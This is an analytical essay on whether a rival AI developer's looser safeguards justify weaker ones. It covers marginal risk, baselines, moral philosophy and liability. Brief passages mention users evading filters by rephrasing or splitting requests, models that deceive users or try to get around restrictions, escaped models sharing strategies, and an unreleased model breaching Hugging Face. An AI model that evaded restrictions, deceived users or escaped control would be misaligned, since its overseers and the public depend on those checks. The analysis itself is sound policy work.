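# How One AI Developer's Relaxed Safeguards Change What Its Rivals Accept

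## What it means for one developer to reset the baseline

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), included a provision allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements, subject to some conditions, if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) reported a day later that critics had singled out this provision.

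The provision touches a general problem in the AI industry. A few companies compete to build the most capable models, largely under safety rules they write for themselves, and each watches what the others release. When one releases a riskier model or loosens a policy, the others may come to treat the looser practice as acceptable and lower their own protections. This is a baseline reset. The baseline is the state of the world against which people compare a model's added risk or a company's conduct, and in a reset one developer's decision changes it for the rest.

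### Safeguards, frameworks and thresholds

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a pathogen. They filter what users type and what the model answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and restrict the most dangerous functions to vetted customers. They guard the weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Testing before release and a commitment to pause development are also safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds sandboxes, closed computing environments that contain a model while researchers work on it. None of these measures works every time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that users can sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or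 breaking it into small steps, so a developer may need several layers of protection at once.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks typically make if-then commitments, meaning that if tests show a model has a dangerous capability, the company applies a particular safeguard before going further. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is called a capability threshold.

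OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document behind the April announcement, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each area of danger. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools of 2021 would have. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without a human once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that point until it has specified adequate protections. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the Critical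 threshold in cybersecurity.

Companies expect to revise their safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updating among the features the policies share. A looser version is therefore weak evidence of a reset until someone has looked at why the company changed it.

An open-weight release, such as DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company published in January 2025, changes conditions for every other developer more or less permanently. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run or modify them outside the developer's control. Filters and account monitoring on the developer's servers don't cover these copies, users can retrain them until they stop refusing requests, and the developer can't recall them. A company that sells access to a model, by contrast, can tighten its safeguards the following week.

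### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from a model, or from all models together. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2 percent with the models already on the market and 2.1 percent with a new one added. The new model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points. The absolute risk from all the models is 2.1 percent, which a government might find intolerable even though the new model added little to it.

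Developers rely on marginal risk partly because absolute risk is so hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they worry about the choice of baseline. A company can compare its model with human performance, the world at some past date, its own previous model, or a competitor's model, and the results can differ widely. A model that adds a lot of risk compared with the world of 2021 may add almost none compared with a world in which a rival released a similar model last month.

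*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that companies state an increase in risk in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Older safety-critical industries have explicit methods for deciding how much risk to tolerate, which AI mostly lacks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations in established risk management estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm, subtract the effect of their protections, and apply these methods to the risk that remains. A competitor's carelessness does not change a tolerance set this way. AI developers have rarely set one that outsiders could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies, and all scored below 25 percent on that criterion. Without a stated limit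 on risk, the easiest comparison for a developer is with what its rivals do.

### Three channels

A looser practice at one developer can reach another through risk accounting, through commercial pressure or through changed expectations.

In risk accounting, a developer judges a safeguard by how much it reduces danger in the world. Consider a filter that stops a model from helping people write malicious software. While no other model will help, the filter may prevent many attacks. Once a rival releases a model that gives the same help freely, the filter prevents fewer, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. The company may conclude that removing the filter would leave the world about as dangerous as before. Williams and colleagues found reasoning of this kind in the frameworks that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI had in force in October 2025. Even a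 company with no commercial interests could make this argument. The argument does require that a dangerous model exist, since a rival that has only announced a weaker policy has not yet given attackers anything to use.

Developers face commercial pressure to relax safeguards because extra testing delays releases and strict filters block some legitimate requests, which sends irritated customers elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this pressure spreads. When one firm cuts its spending on safety, it improves its expected position in the market and worsens that of its competitors, so they make the same cut. All of them end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but with less safety than any of them would have preferred.

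*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to quantify a related pressure on laboratories to hurry. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's future, while a commercial prize depends on when each laboratory arrives. In one calibration, removing the contest for the prize closes 69 percent of the gap in research pace between competing laboratories and laboratories under a common rule. The share is 69 percent when the contest is removed before the gap's other cause, and 44 percent when averaged over both orders. These results suggest that the pull of a prize could be strong, but they come from a model of research pace and are not evidence that any company has dropped a safeguard.

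Competition can also give developers a reason to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff. A rival's lapse might then be an opportunity to stand out. They also observe that no framework gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for lowering safeguards, although safeguards plainly require money and time. Published policies are therefore unlikely to show whether commercial pressure is at work.

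A developer that relaxes its safeguards can also influence its rivals by changing what people consider normal. An employee who wants two more weeks of testing will find it harder to argue for them when a competitor has just released a similar model after one week of testing. Customers ask why this assistant refuses a question that another one answers. Officials drafting a rule judge what is reasonable by what the industry already does. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a young technology is especially open to this because it has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline. This channel is the hardest of the three to document because expectations can shift without anyone making a decision.

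A single release can act through all three channels at once, and the reason a company gives publicly for its response may differ from its actual reason. For example, a company that drops a filter because it was losing customers may say that the filter no longer made the world safer.

### What a reset is not

Standards can also slip inside one organisation without any influence from a competitor. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Barkett and colleagues apply the idea to AI companies. An organisation breaks one of its own safety norms and nothing bad happens. After enough uneventful repetitions, its members no longer see a violation. Engineers on the shuttle programme had recorded erosion of the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets for years, and each safe flight made the next approval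 easier. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind this kind of drift:

- production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof onto whoever urges caution;
- false assurance from earlier successes;
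- structural secrecy, meaning that divisions of labour and reporting lines keep warnings from the people who could act on them;
- the erosion of independent oversight.

None of these requires a rival with looser standards. An AI company could go through the whole sequence alone, releasing one model after thin testing, seeing no disaster, and testing the next one a little less. It would be relying on its own record, whereas a company in a reset is responding to another company's conduct.

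The Boeing 737 MAX, another of their cases, is closer to a baseline reset because Boeing was responding to a rival. When Airbus announced its A320neo, Boeing chose to modify the existing 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The modified design came to include flight-control software that relied on a single sensor, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. This was competitive pressure, which may be just as dangerous as a baseline reset but is different, because Airbus had offered a competing aircraft and had not relaxed a safety practice that Boeing then copied. The AI equivalent would be a company that rushes its testing because a competitor has released a better model with every safeguard in place.

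Developers can also make similar changes independently. Two companies may shorten their manual reviews in the same season because both have bought the same automated testing tools, or drop the same filter because the same research showed that it did not work. They may also add safeguards for a shared reason. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues attribute this to the developers' own tests, which could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A common cause can produce similar changes close together in time, whether or not the companies influence each other.

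### A test for particular cases

Four questions help to tell a reset from its lookalikes:

1. Did the rival's move come first?
2. Did the follower cite it?
3. Did the follower's change match the rival's in kind?
4. Is there another explanation?

The follower's timing is judged by when it decided to loosen a safeguard, which may be months before it announced the change. If it decided before the first developer loosened its own, there was no reset. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies counted the systems they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it assumed that the others would. A company that loosens a safeguard on that assumption falls outside the definition, because no rival has loosened anything yet.

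When a company names a rival's release and explains what it changed as a result, that is strong evidence that the release influenced it. It isn't conclusive, because the company may be using the rival to excuse something it wanted to do anyway. If a company doesn't mention a rival, that proves little, because companies are reluctant to discuss commercial motives. Internal documents and testimony from former employees are better evidence than a press release.

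How closely the safeguard a company relaxes will match the one its rival relaxed depends on the channel. Under risk accounting, the match should be close. A rival's unfiltered biology model may weaken the case for a biology filter, but it has no bearing on how carefully a company should test for hacking ability. Under commercial pressure, the match can be looser, because a company that needs to save three weeks may save them on any safeguard.

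Looking for other explanations usually takes the most work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the changes to the Astra findings and to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by another of OpenAI's unreleased models, though an observer might have suspected that a competitor prompted them. Barkett and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb: policy revisions that follow new safety information look like learning, while those that follow competitive events look like normalization. The rule can't establish whether a rival's looser practice caused a revision, because a competitor's excellent new product is also a competitive event. All four questions depend on whether the follower would have made the change if the rival had changed nothing.

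An invented case shows how the answers can differ. In March a developer named Alder releases an open-weight model that can find and exploit flaws in software, with no restriction on who may use it. In May its competitor Birch stops checking the identity of customers who want its model's hacking functions and cuts pre-release testing from six weeks to three. Birch's announcement mentions "the wider availability of security tools" without naming anyone. Birch has been building automated tests since the previous autumn, and its business customers have complained since January that the identity checks are slow.

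The shorter testing is probably not a reset. Birch was preparing for it long before March, the automated tests explain it well enough, and Alder's release didn't reveal how long Alder had tested. The end of the identity checks is harder to judge. It came after Alder's release, concerns the same capability, and removes a kind of access limit that Alder never imposed. The announcement fits Alder's model, but it would also fit a dozen other tools. The complaints could also explain the decision, but Birch had put up with them for months and acted only once customers could get the same functions from Alder without any check. A reset is therefore the more likely explanation, and it could plausibly have happened through risk accounting or commercial pressure. An internal proposal from February to scrap the checks would be strong evidence against a reset, while an April memo about customers leaving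 for Alder's model would come close to proving it.

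## The argument that a rival's riskier model justifies weaker safeguards

Birch, the invented developer that stopped checking the identity of customers who wanted its hacking functions, could defend that decision by risk accounting, since anyone could already download Alder's model and the checks were stopping almost nobody. In general form, the argument has four premises:

1. A rival's model has the dangerous capability.
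2. The rival's model lacks safeguards equivalent to the company's own.
3. The company would therefore add little risk by lowering its safeguards.
4. A safeguard that reduces little risk is not worth its cost.

The argument's conclusion is that a company may lower its safeguards if a rival's model is riskier. Williams and colleagues found that six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors, but only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for measuring risk that way.

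In the strongest case for the argument, the rival's model is open-weight, every serious attacker knows about it and can run it, and it is at least as good as the company's own model at everything an attacker might want. The company's safeguard also blocks biology students along with would-be poisoners, and it occupies a dozen engineers who could be protecting the company's model weights from thieves. The safeguard then protects nobody, and moving the engineers to security would make the world slightly safer. An objector has to show either that real cases differ from this one or that the company has some reason to keep the safeguard anyway.

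### Judging a rival's model from outside

Williams and colleagues divide the company's task into three steps. The company must determine that the rival's model has passed a capability threshold, that the rival has no equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. They found nothing in the frameworks about how a company would carry out any of these steps.

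When a company judges a rival's capability, the dangerous mistake is to overestimate it, because the company then drops a safeguard in response to a threat that doesn't exist yet. Companies have trouble measuring even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections, called ASL-3, although it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them. It would know far less about a competitor's model. A competitor's announcements may leave out or exaggerate results, or rely on tests that don't match the company's own. Developers sometimes cooperate on evaluations, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, which would help reduce this uncertainty.

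Comparing base models can also miss differences between the products built on them. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that capability increasingly comes from improvements that don't depend on advances in the base model. Two companies could have base models with the same test scores but sell products of quite different power, because one has built better tools around its model. If the company with the stronger product lowered its safeguards because the scores matched, it would give attackers capabilities that the rival had not given them.

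With safeguards, the dangerous mistake is the opposite one, where the company underestimates what its rival has in place. Outsiders can see a model refuse a request, but they can't easily see what the developer filtered out of the training data or which accounts its staff are investigating. Developers keep some of these measures quiet for competitive, security or confidentiality reasons, and two quite different techniques may protect equally well. Williams and colleagues also point out that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work, so it is doubtful that they can judge whether a rival's are equivalent. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI's review of rival deployments draws on "any public evidence of the safeguards applied for those models", so a rival that keeps its safeguards secret will look less protected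 than it is.

The two factual premises are easiest to establish for open-weight models, because a company can download the rival's model, test it for as long as it likes, and know that there is no hidden filter between a downloaded copy and its user. They are hardest to establish for models that a rival runs on its own servers.

However, small doubts about each claim add up. If a company is 80 percent sure of the rival's capability, 80 percent sure that the rival's safeguards are missing, and 80 percent sure that its own change would do little harm, it should be only about 51 percent sure of all three together, assuming the doubts are independent. The people making the judgment also work for a firm that stands to save money by weakening its safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own protections or underrate their competitors', and that competitive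 pressure could make this worse.

### When misuse would stay the same

Even a company that has judged its rival correctly needs to know how much added risk is too much. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 ruled out a change that would "meaningfully" increase the risk of severe harm, and Anthropic's policy of May 2025 described the increase as "small", but neither company quantified its term. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of safety frameworks generally. The company therefore has to set its own limit and work out which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, before reaching it.

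For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions under which the total risk would stay the same if a company matched the weaker safeguards of an equally capable rival, but they doubt that any of the three holds.

The argument assumes that attackers know about the rival's riskier model. They may not, since information about its dangerous capabilities might not be public, and an attacker who doesn't know which model is riskiest may use the most famous one. The argument therefore becomes weaker the better known a company is relative to its riskier rival.

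The argument also holds only if attackers can easily switch to the rival's model. Williams and colleagues think this is probably true in most cases. But someone who is used to typing into a website may struggle to run an open-weight model, which can require powerful hardware and some technical skill. An attacker may also already be using the company's own model, in which case the safeguard is the only obstacle.

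Williams and colleagues think the condition least likely to hold is that attackers gain nothing by using the two models together. One model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code for it, so a second unprotected model can be useful even to someone who already has the first. They cite 2024 work by Erik Jones and others on how adversaries can combine models that are individually safe.

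An invented example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose that 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. The rival's unprotected model is available to 600 of them, who can find and use it, while the other 400 either haven't heard of it or can't get it to work. The company then lowers its safeguards, and 200 of those 400 succeed with its better-known model. Successful misuse rises by a third, from 600 cases to 800. The company was therefore wrong to conclude that the rival's model justified weaker safeguards, even though it had correctly judged how capable and poorly protected that model was.

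Combining models makes this worse. If 60 of the original 600 start using both models and each does twice as much damage as before, total harm rises by 43 percent, from 600 units to 860.

The company would be right if the rival's model already served 990 of the 1,000 and the company's change let in 5 of the remaining 10, because misuse would then rise by only about half a percent. The size of the increase depends on how many people the company's safeguard stops who would not have succeeded elsewhere. In the first example, to keep the increase below 1 percent, the company would have to be confident that fewer than 6 of the 400 would get through, which is hard to know because these people mostly try to stay hidden.

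### Accidents and loss of control

The argument fits misuse best because an attacker can choose between models. Someone determined to do harm will look for the weakest safeguards available, so once one unprotected model exists, a second may add no further risk. The argument fits accidents less well, because people who get dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, for example, weren't looking for the model most likely to give it.

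Accident risks therefore tend to grow with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice, assistance with suicide attempts and the mental health effects sometimes called "AI psychosis". Suppose that a model with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in 100,000. A rival with 10 million users harms 100 people. If a company with 50 million users weakens its safeguards to the same level, it harms another 500, making the total six times as large. The only users who don't add to this increase are those who would otherwise have used the rival's model, because they were already exposed. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety requirements because a competitor had caused more deaths.

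The argument is no stronger for loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers can no longer stop. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. Ten such models would bring the total to about 9.6 percent.

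Those figures depend on the models failing independently, which is questionable. Developers build their models in similar ways, so the models may fail for the same reasons. If two models would fail only in the same circumstances, and one failure were enough for disaster, the second model would add no risk. However, Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, in which case the combined risk could be greater than the sum of the separate risks.

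One safeguard often covers several dangers. Testing before release can reveal that a model helps with bioweapons, but also that it deceives its users or tries to get around restrictions. A rival's failure to guard against misuse is therefore a poor reason to shorten testing.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Philosophers studied the moral version of this argument long before AI companies made it. Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 paper, considers a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did the work, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job. Glover notes that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it. Yet the argument is surprisingly hard to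 answer for anyone who judges actions by their consequences.

Glover separates the claim that an action makes very little difference from the claim that it makes none. He answers the first with a story in which 100 armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has done anyone noticeable harm, but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility, according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper. The principle applies naturally to accident risks from AI, because each company's contribution is real however thinly it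 is spread.

The rule doesn't help where there is a sharp cut-off. Glover accepts that an extra vote for a candidate who has already won doesn't change the result. A filter on one model might be equally useless if every attacker already had an unprotected alternative. In cases like that, Glover looks at the side effects. The scientist who turns down the job could do useful research instead. A principled refusal may influence colleagues, while accepting the job makes the work a little more respectable. Some side effects reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals and compares to a run on a currency, in which each person who stops buying reduces confidence and leads others to stop.

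These effects are sometimes too small to matter. Glover concedes that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job. Someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell would be in a different position, because people would notice. A leading AI developer is much more like Russell. When it drops a safeguard, its customers, its competitors and the officials who write the rules all find out. If the developer counts only the attackers its filter would have stopped, it overlooks how its decision may reset the baseline.

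Glover also thinks it makes sense to complain of unfairness when one person stops pushing a car uphill, because the others then have to push harder, but not when someone stays home from an election, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. The Pomona notes reply that unfairness might be wrong even when it burdens nobody. On either view, a company that drops a costly safeguard looks more like the person who stops pushing. If it attracts customers by doing so, the companies that keep theirs find it harder to continue.

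In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died, so if only the effects of each single act mattered, neither would have done wrong. Parfit calls this conclusion absurd. He argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

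In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they leave all the victims in agony, but each can truthfully claim that no victim would notice if he stopped. Parfit holds that each acts just as wrongly as a torturer who alone inflicts that agony on one person. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, argues that this kind of judgment need not give any moral weight to merely taking part, because an act's relevant effects can include what the set of acts brings about.

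### How each developer can cite the other

Two companies can end up in the position of Parfit's shooters without intending to. Suppose Cedar and Elm sell access to equally capable models, and attackers can switch freely between them. The number of successful attacks each year depends on which companies filter dangerous requests.

| | Elm keeps its filter | Elm drops its filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Cedar keeps its filter** | 10 | 100 |
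| **Cedar drops its filter** | 100 | 100 |

If Cedar moves first, it adds 90 attacks, and at that moment it can't use the argument, because Elm's model is still protected. Elm then looks at a world with 100 attacks, calculates that dropping its own filter would add none, and drops it. When Cedar next reviews its policy, Elm's unfiltered model is part of the world that Cedar compares itself with. Cedar now finds that its own missing filter adds nothing either. Both calculations are correct, and the 90 extra attacks appear in neither of them. (Which date a company compares itself with matters a great deal here.)

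Under Parfit's rule, the group that does the harm is the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If Cedar and Elm would each have dropped their filters regardless of the other, both are in the group. But if Elm dropped its filter only because Cedar had, Cedar alone could have prevented the whole harm, so Elm is outside the group.

In a parallel case from Parfit, X has poisoned a man, who will soon die painfully. Y can save another person's life only in a way that also kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit blames X and not Y, because Y would not have killed the man if X had not poisoned him. A company that weakens a safeguard after a rival does may have a similar defence, but only if it really would have kept the safeguard had the rival kept its own. A natural test is whether the company restores the safeguard when the rival does.

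In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) later withdrew the appeal to sets of acts and argued that it is enough to ask what each person should do given what that person has reason to believe about the others. On this view, each person should still hold back if doing so does no harm and there is any chance that enough others will hold back too.

When a safeguard is costly, whether to keep it depends on how likely the rival is to have one too. Suppose that running Cedar's filter for a year costs as much as the harm from one attack, and that the filter prevents 90 attacks if Elm also has a filter and none if Elm doesn't. Cedar should keep its filter as long as the chance of Elm having one is better than 1 in 90, or about 1.1 percent. A more expensive filter would require a higher chance. A company that treats its rival's current lack of a filter as permanent sets this chance at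 zero, which is a strong assumption because the industry rewrites its policies every few months.

### Effort with no effect

Defenders of the argument can reply that a safeguard with no effect takes effort that could reduce risk elsewhere. Telling a company to keep such a safeguard because of what the company and its rivals do together would then leave people worse off.

Parfit's own examples support them. In one, a hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift and save them all. Four people are ready to do it, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. Someone who divided the credit equally would join, since a fifth of the hundred lives is twenty, more than the ten they could save elsewhere. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining would save nobody and the ten others would die. In another example,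 a cart carrying water to wounded men holds a thousand pints and is already full. Adding another pint would only make a pint overflow, and Parfit thinks nobody has a moral reason to do it.

These examples show why a company shouldn't keep a safeguard just to do its share. If every attacker really can get the same help from another model, the people maintaining the filter should probably be working on something else, such as securing the company's model weights or detecting attacks already under way.

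But the fifth rescuer is justified by going off and saving the ten. A company that drops a filter and uses the savings to release its next model sooner hasn't done the equivalent. Its case would be much stronger if it named the other safety work and showed that it had funded it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy partly addressed this. The company promised that if it lowered its safeguards because of a rival's riskier model, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

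Another difference is that the miners are safe, while the harm in the AI case is still happening. If Cedar could persuade Elm to restore its filter along with Cedar's own, that would prevent 90 attacks a year. So a company that finds its own safeguard useless because of a rival has an unusually strong reason to try to change what the rival does.

### The attack on marginal risk itself

David Scott Krueger, who started the nonprofit Evitable, rejects this argument altogether in a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance every month of causing a pandemic. Its conduct would not become acceptable because a second laboratory was equally careless. Krueger also objects that measuring a developer's risk against its rivals' discourages cooperation, since developers should be agreeing not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks.

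The laboratory example is convincing about accidents, where each careless organisation adds its own chance of disaster, but it doesn't settle what to do about a filter that attackers can easily avoid. Williams and colleagues mention that biosecurity researchers do occasionally reason about marginal risk in the way Krueger dislikes. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more relatively low, while a new pathogen would bring new dangers. However, that work is done under strict regulatory oversight, which AI development lacks.

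Krueger also made a rough estimate in the post that, with between three and ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Krueger argued that even a tenth of a serious risk of human extinction would be unacceptable. A commenter showed that the estimate can fail badly. Suppose that each of three developers has an independent 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the first to build one has only a 10 percent chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28 percent. With two developers it would be 86.4 percent, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

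The commenter offered this as a correction, but it also shows how much risk the measure can miss. The three developers are identical, so any of them could regard itself as the third. If each reports a marginal risk of 2.88 points, the reports add up to 8.64 points, leaving more than 80 points of an 89-point risk attributed to no developer. The commenter recognised this problem and called the failure to consider coordination a major flaw in such calculations.

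Krueger accepted the correction and revised the post, adding that risks from similar technology are correlated, which would also make the original estimate too high. He suggested that with odds this bad, the developers' situation might be closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, everyone prefers to cooperate as long as they trust the others to do the same, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. No sensible developer would want to run an 80 percent risk of extinction, even if it had no competitors.

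In another reply, a commenter argued that nobody justifies building advanced AI on these grounds, and that people do it because they think their own involvement improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an institutional standard, whatever individual researchers believe. The commenter's argument differs from the one companies have put in their frameworks. A developer that thinks its participation makes the world safer needs evidence of that, and a rival's bad safeguards don't provide it.

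### Legal liability

Courts have had to deal with defendants who each blame the others. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could correctly argue that the worker would have become ill even if it had provided protection, because the other four did not. Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct, so all five might escape liability. In some jurisdictions, courts set this test aside when several parties contributed to the harm, and hold each company liable.

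Williams and colleagues think AI developers could face something similar when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example by generating sexual images of someone without consent. They don't attempt a full legal analysis, and the outcome would depend on the jurisdiction. The comparison is weaker for harms such as a cyberattack, where the attacker may have used only one model. The asbestos worker was exposed at several mines, but the developer of that model would be arguing about what the attacker could have done with a different one.

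A developer that removes a safeguard may be in a worse legal position than one that never had it. Introducing the safeguard showed that the company knew about the danger. Williams and colleagues point out that the company would struggle to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

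## Fixed and moving baselines for measuring risk

Cedar and Elm each found that its missing filter added no risk, because each included the other's unfiltered model in its baseline. If both had used the last year in which both filters were running, when there were 10 successful attacks, each would have found an increase of 90 attacks. The two calculations cover the same attacks and models and differ only in the date used for comparison.

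A fixed baseline is a comparison point tied to a past date, such as the tools available in 2021. A moving baseline includes whatever models rivals have released so far. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. Its "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, and its "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The term "pre-AI" is a little loose, since the paper's example is a world with 2023-level technology, when millions of people already used chatbots.

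Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a June 2025 report from an industry association of six large developers, shows some of the variety. Microsoft considered what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enables outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, and counted other companies' frontier models among those tools. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and "existing tools". Its framework gives internet search as an example, so it is unclear whether a rival's chatbot also counts.

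The word "existing" causes much of the problem because what it refers to changes each year. A company could put the word in its policy with search engines in mind and later apply the same wording to a market full of capable models.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is also unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own earlier models. If it does, the company can compare each model with its last one and let risk rise gradually, even without a reckless rival. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to this practice for open-weight releases in particular, calling it "a slippery slope".

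### Both baselines in one policy

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses fixed dates to decide what counts as dangerous. The High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have helped in 2024.

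A rival's release can't change these definitions. A new biology model that gives novices the same amount of help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered is still rated High, no matter how many other biology models are on the market.

OpenAI uses a moving baseline when it chooses safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, judges whether the protections for a release are sufficient, and one factor it considers is the risk already present from other developers' deployments. A model can therefore count as dangerous compared with 2021 but need less protection because of what rivals are selling today. There is some logic to this, since the definition is used to decide whether a model is dangerous, while the review is about how much a safeguard would help. But the fixed date in the definition guarantees only that the review takes place, and the public's protection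 depends on the safeguards themselves.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026, also contains both baselines. A model reaches the policy's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

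The fixed date in that footnote prevents a rival's release from changing which models meet the threshold. Without it, if a rival released a model that could replace the specialist, a team would no longer "otherwise" need to recruit one, so an equally capable Anthropic model would fall below the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, by contrast, has no fixed date. It applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and readers have to guess whether that means more help than a search engine gives or more than a competitor's chatbot does.

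When deciding whether to go ahead with a model, Anthropic can also argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. But it must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months that analyse the absolute risk remaining from each type of threat after safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is limited. Readers should therefore be able to see the total risk rising, although publishing it doesn't stop the rise.

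A company can change a fixed baseline date when it revises the policy that contains it. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. If a company moved its comparison year forward with each revision, its baseline would in effect be a moving one.

### How small increases accumulate

A rule might let a developer release a model if it is no more than 10 percent riskier than the riskiest model already available. If developers take turns releasing models exactly at the limit, each release becomes the baseline for the next. After *n* releases, the newest model is 1.1ⁿ times as risky as the original baseline model.

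| Release | Risk compared with the previous release | Risk compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 5th | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 10th | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 20th | 1.1 times | 6.7 times |

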